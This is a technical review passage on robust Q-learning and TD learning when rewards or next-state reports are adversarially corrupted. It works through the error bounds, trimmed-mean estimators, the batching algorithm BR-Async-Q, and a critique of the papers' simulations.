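Work on robust Q-learning started with synchronous sampling, in which a simulator supplies a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair at every step. This data is easier to handle because it removes the dependence between observations. Maity and Mitra (2024) assumed it in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, but allowed a strong adversary that sees everything and may falsify all the rewards at a given step, as long as the falsified steps never exceed a fraction ε of the steps so far.

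Plain Q-learning fails even under Huber contamination, and it can end up preferring the worse action. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns −1, and the future is the same after both. In 1% of the steps, the adversary reports −C for the good action and +C for the bad one. Once C exceeds 99, the bad action has the higher average reward. At C = 199, the good action averages −1 and the bad one averages 1. Increasing C further can drive the estimates arbitrarily far from Q*.

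The remedy is to replace the latest reward for each pair with a trimmed mean of all past rewards for that pair, and to cap the result at a threshold. A persistent error Δ in the reward estimates then adds at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1−γ) to the error in Q. If the rewards lie between −r and r and ε is below 1/16, the largest error over all pairs after N steps is, up to logarithms, of order

r/((1−γ)^(5/2) √N) + r√ε/(1−γ).

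The abstract gives the corruption term as O(ε), but the theorem has √ε, and this time the error is not squared.

When rewards lie in a known range, clipping them to that range limits the corruption bias in the reward to 2εr, which avoids the √ε term that Maity and Mitra conjectured was unavoidable. At 1% corruption, this limit is 0.02r, compared with 0.1r for r√ε. Their conjecture does hold for rewards with finite variance and no known range, a case their paper covers in an extension.

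### Q-learning from a single path

On a real path, the learner observes only one state–action pair at each step, and some pairs may come up rarely. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses this case under Huber contamination. Its algorithm, Robust Async-Q, keeps a separate list of past rewards for each pair and applies the trimmed mean to the list for the current pair. If the result lies beyond a threshold that shrinks over time, the algorithm uses 0 instead.

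The first theorem assumes that each state is drawn independently from the stationary distribution. The corruption term is then of order s√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)), where s is a bound on the standard deviation of the rewards and λ_min is the smallest long-run frequency of any state-action pair. The paper also proves the lower bound that was missing in 2024, showing that no algorithm can avoid an error of order s√ε/(1−γ), even with synchronous sampling.

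If the rewards have no noise, every clean reward for a pair equals the true mean. Once most of the recorded rewards for each pair are clean, the plain median recovers that mean exactly, which removes the corruption bias.

Robust Async-Q keeps its threshold at 0 until it has visited every state-action pair often enough, so it treats every reward as 0 during this initial period. For 250 pairs, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a period of at least 357,000 steps, and longer if some pairs are rarer than others.

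**Unknown reward statistics.** The threshold depends on bounds for the mean and variance of the rewards. A second version of the algorithm, Robust Async-RAQ, replaces the larger of the two bounds with t^p, where t is the current step and p is a positive integer. This eventually exceeds the true bound, however large. The corruption term keeps its order, and the chance term gets slightly larger.

The proof becomes harder, because a threshold that grows like t^p allows the estimates of Q to reach order N^p in rare cases. The random errors from the next states form a martingale, and the usual Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses the largest step the martingale could ever take. The paper instead uses an inequality that Shamir and Spencer published in 1987. Suppose each of n steps is always at most b in size, and at most c except with probability r, where b√r is at most c. Then, except with probability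 δ + 2n√r, the martingale moves by at most

c√(32n log(2/δ)) + nb√r.

For n = 10,000, c = 1, b = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the usual inequality gives a bound of 3.9 million. If large steps are rare enough, with r = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, the refined inequality gives about 1,565, with a total failure probability of 0.002. If no step could exceed 1, the usual inequality would give 390. To make large steps this rare, the algorithm has to give the trimmed mean a much smaller failure probability. This increases the error bound only slightly, because the bound depends on that probability only through a logarithm.

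When the data come from a single path, so that the states are dependent, the algorithm thins them as RUMEM does, keeping every g-th record (state, action, reward and next state). Thinning multiplies the chance term by √g and does not change the corruption term. The algorithm requires the mixing time, λ_min and an upper bound on ε.

This thinning seems unnecessary for the reward estimates. Each time the chain visits a state-action pair, the clean reward is a fresh draw from that pair's reward distribution, whatever happened before. So the first hundred clean rewards for a pair are independent even if the chain mixes slowly, and slow mixing only affects how long they take to collect. This argument does not apply to Robust-TD, because each of its features combines rewards from many states. Mean estimation on a Markov path is therefore harder for policy evaluation with features than for Q-learning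 with a table.

### One update per batch

The upper bound for Robust Async-Q has a factor of 1/λ_min that the lower bound lacks. In July 2026 Maity and Mitra removed it with a new algorithm, BR-Async-Q, which divides the run into long batches and updates the table only once per batch:

1. Hold the current table Q fixed and collect data for the whole batch.
2. For each pair, take the trimmed mean of its rewards, and clip the result at a threshold.
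3. For each pair, also average the values max Q(s′, a′) over the next states reported after it.
4. Add γ times the second estimate to the first, and move every entry of the table toward its result.

About 2 log(N)/(1−γ) batches are enough, or 56 for a million steps and γ = 0.5. If only the rewards are corrupted, the corruption term is of order s√ε/(1−γ), which matches the lower bound. The chance term also improves, as its dependence on λ_min drops from 1/λ_min^(3/2) in the earlier theorem to 1/√λ_min.

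With 100 states and 40 actions, there are 4,000 state-action pairs, so λ_min is at most 1/4,000. If the reward variance is 10, γ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the new corruption term is 0.63 before constants. The old term is at least 2,500, even though no value exceeds 20 if the mean rewards are at most 10.

Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to the lower variance of batch averages, but the old factor may have come more from the proof than from the algorithm. A rare pair's entry changes only when the learner visits that pair, so infrequent visits slow its progress toward the right value and the damage from false rewards by the same amount. A strong adversary can still exploit rare pairs, though. If all 4,000 pairs are equally frequent, an adversary who may falsify 1% of the rewards can falsify every reward for 40 of them. Under Huber contamination, the adversary cannot concentrate its attack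 in this way.

### False reports of the next state

BR-Async-Q also allows false reports of the next state. A false reward can be arbitrarily large, but a false state must be one of the existing states, so its value is limited by the entries in the learner's table. Maity and Mitra prove that no entry exceeds a constant times m/(1−γ), where m is the larger of the bounds on the mean reward and its standard deviation. If a fraction ε_S of the state reports is false, the resulting bias is of order mε_S/(1−γ)². The bias is proportional to ε_S instead of √ε_S because the range of the table's entries is known.

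This term grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With m = s = 1 and 1% corruption of both kinds, the reward term and the state term are both of order 1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the reward term is 10 and the state term is 100, as large as the values.

The proof assumes that states are drawn independently and leaves the case of a single path through the Markov chain to blocking arguments. This step is reasonable for corrupted rewards because the coupling lemma covers it.

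In this model, the report of the next state can be false, but the learner always sees its current state correctly. On a single path, the next state becomes the current state one step later, so the learner could ignore the report and wait to see the true state. The theorem is therefore useful for separately recorded transitions, but it does not cover a path on which the learner also mistakes its current state.

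### The simulations

All four papers on TD(0) and Q-learning are mainly theoretical, but the three later ones include simulations. The table shows the main simulation designs that use artificial environments.

| Algorithm | Environment | γ | Corruption | False rewards | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 100 states, 10 features | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Robust Async-Q | 25 states, 10 actions | 0.7 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | Shifted by −10⁴ | 100 |
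| Robust Async-Q | 50 states, 20 actions | 0.9 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | Shifted by −10⁵ | 100 |
| BR-Async-Q | 100 states, 40 actions | 0.5 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, and 20% | Shifted by −10⁶ | 100 |
| BR-Async-Q | 100 states, 40 actions | 0.5 | Rewards 0.5% to 2%, next states 0.1% to 1% | −10⁸ | 100 |

In the first experiment, the true rewards lay between 0 and 5, and the attack added about 100 to the average reward in every state. TD(0) settled far from the correct weights when its step size shrank, and fluctuated widely when the step size stayed at 0.1. Robust-TD settled near the correct weights under the same kind of attack. Its remaining error increased with the variance of the reward noise, which ranged from 1 to 5, but not with the size of the false rewards.

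In the Q-learning experiments, plain Q-learning also made large errors, while the robust versions settled in a neighborhood of Q*. False next states were uniformly random in both BR-Async-Q designs. One test had no corruption, only heavy-tailed noise from a scaled Student's t distribution with variances from 1 to 10. Plain Q-learning lost much of its accuracy there too, while Robust Async-Q remained stable.

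*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* also reports tests on three standard small games, with particular rewards corrupted at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In FrozenLake, the learner crosses an 8 × 8 grid containing holes, and the adversary sometimes replaces the reward for reaching the goal with a number between −10 and −10⁹. In Taxi, the adversary similarly corrupts the reward for delivering a passenger. Training lasted 90,000 episodes in FrozenLake and 80,000 in Taxi.

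In the third game, CliffWalking, corruption makes training rewards a poor measure of success. The learner normally loses 100 for stepping off a cliff, but the adversary sometimes reports a gain of up to 100,000 instead. A learner that keeps walking off the cliff can therefore collect high training rewards. For this reason, the table was frozen at intervals and tested in a clean copy of the game, where the best possible total reward is about −13. By this measure too, the robust version did better than plain Q-learning.

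### What the simulations leave untested

These attacks greatly distort an ordinary average, but they are easy to recognize. When the true mean rewards are at most 10, even a crude cutoff would remove a reward of −10⁶. The attack in the lower bound uses values of about ρ/√ε, or 22 for a noise variance of 5 and 1% corruption, which could be genuine draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. These values would shift plain Q-learning's estimates by only about 0.45 at γ = 0.5, so a robust algorithm could improve on it only slightly in that case. A harder test would use an attack designed against the trimmed mean, with false values just inside its cutoffs.

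The theorems also don't cover some of the simulated settings. At 20% corruption, the trimming rule that Maity and Mitra give for BR-Async-Q would clip 240% of the data at each end, so the simulation cannot have followed it as written. The theorem also requires far more data than the simulation used. With 4,000 equally frequent state-action pairs, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it applies only from about 740 million steps, with batches of nine million.

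Maity and Mitra tested batches of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps, with 50 batches per run. If these runs used the same 4,000 pairs and observed one pair per step, a batch of 1,000 steps would leave at least three quarters of the pairs unvisited. A batch of 10,000 would provide an average of 2.5 rewards per pair, too few for a trimmed mean to reject any. The algorithm would then have to rely mostly on the threshold to limit the effect of corrupted rewards. The results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain why they are good.

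The algorithms take ε as an input, and these experiments do not test what happens when this value is too low. The artificial environments corrupt rewards at random times, so they include neither outages nor an adversary who targets rare pairs. The theorems also assume that a fixed policy generates the data. In practice, a learner usually changes its behavior as it learns, as it did in FrozenLake, so false rewards can affect which states it visits.

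The Q-learning experiments also use only tables, with one entry for each state-action pair. The largest artificial environment had 100 states and 50 actions, or 5,000 entries. Methods that store the past rewards for each pair do not carry over directly to problems where the learner rarely sees the same state twice, such as those with camera images. Even with a table, memory use grows with the length of the run, or with the length of the batch for BR-Async-Q. Maity and Mitra suggest using estimators that keep only a short summary of the past.

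Larger tests of learning from corrupted data exist for other methods. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of a data set from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning. Some tests corrupt the data at random, while others use the value estimates of a previously trained learner to find the most damaging changes. The corruption affects states and actions as well as rewards. The method trains a neural network by looking for parameters whose performance does not drop sharply when they change slightly. It has no bound like those above.

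Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which introduces a shared benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, describes evaluation in the field as fragmented, with custom code and inconsistent protocols. Its benchmark first trains a policy and then measures how well the policy withstands attacks of different strengths. It does not test whether a learner can find a good policy when some of its training rewards are false.
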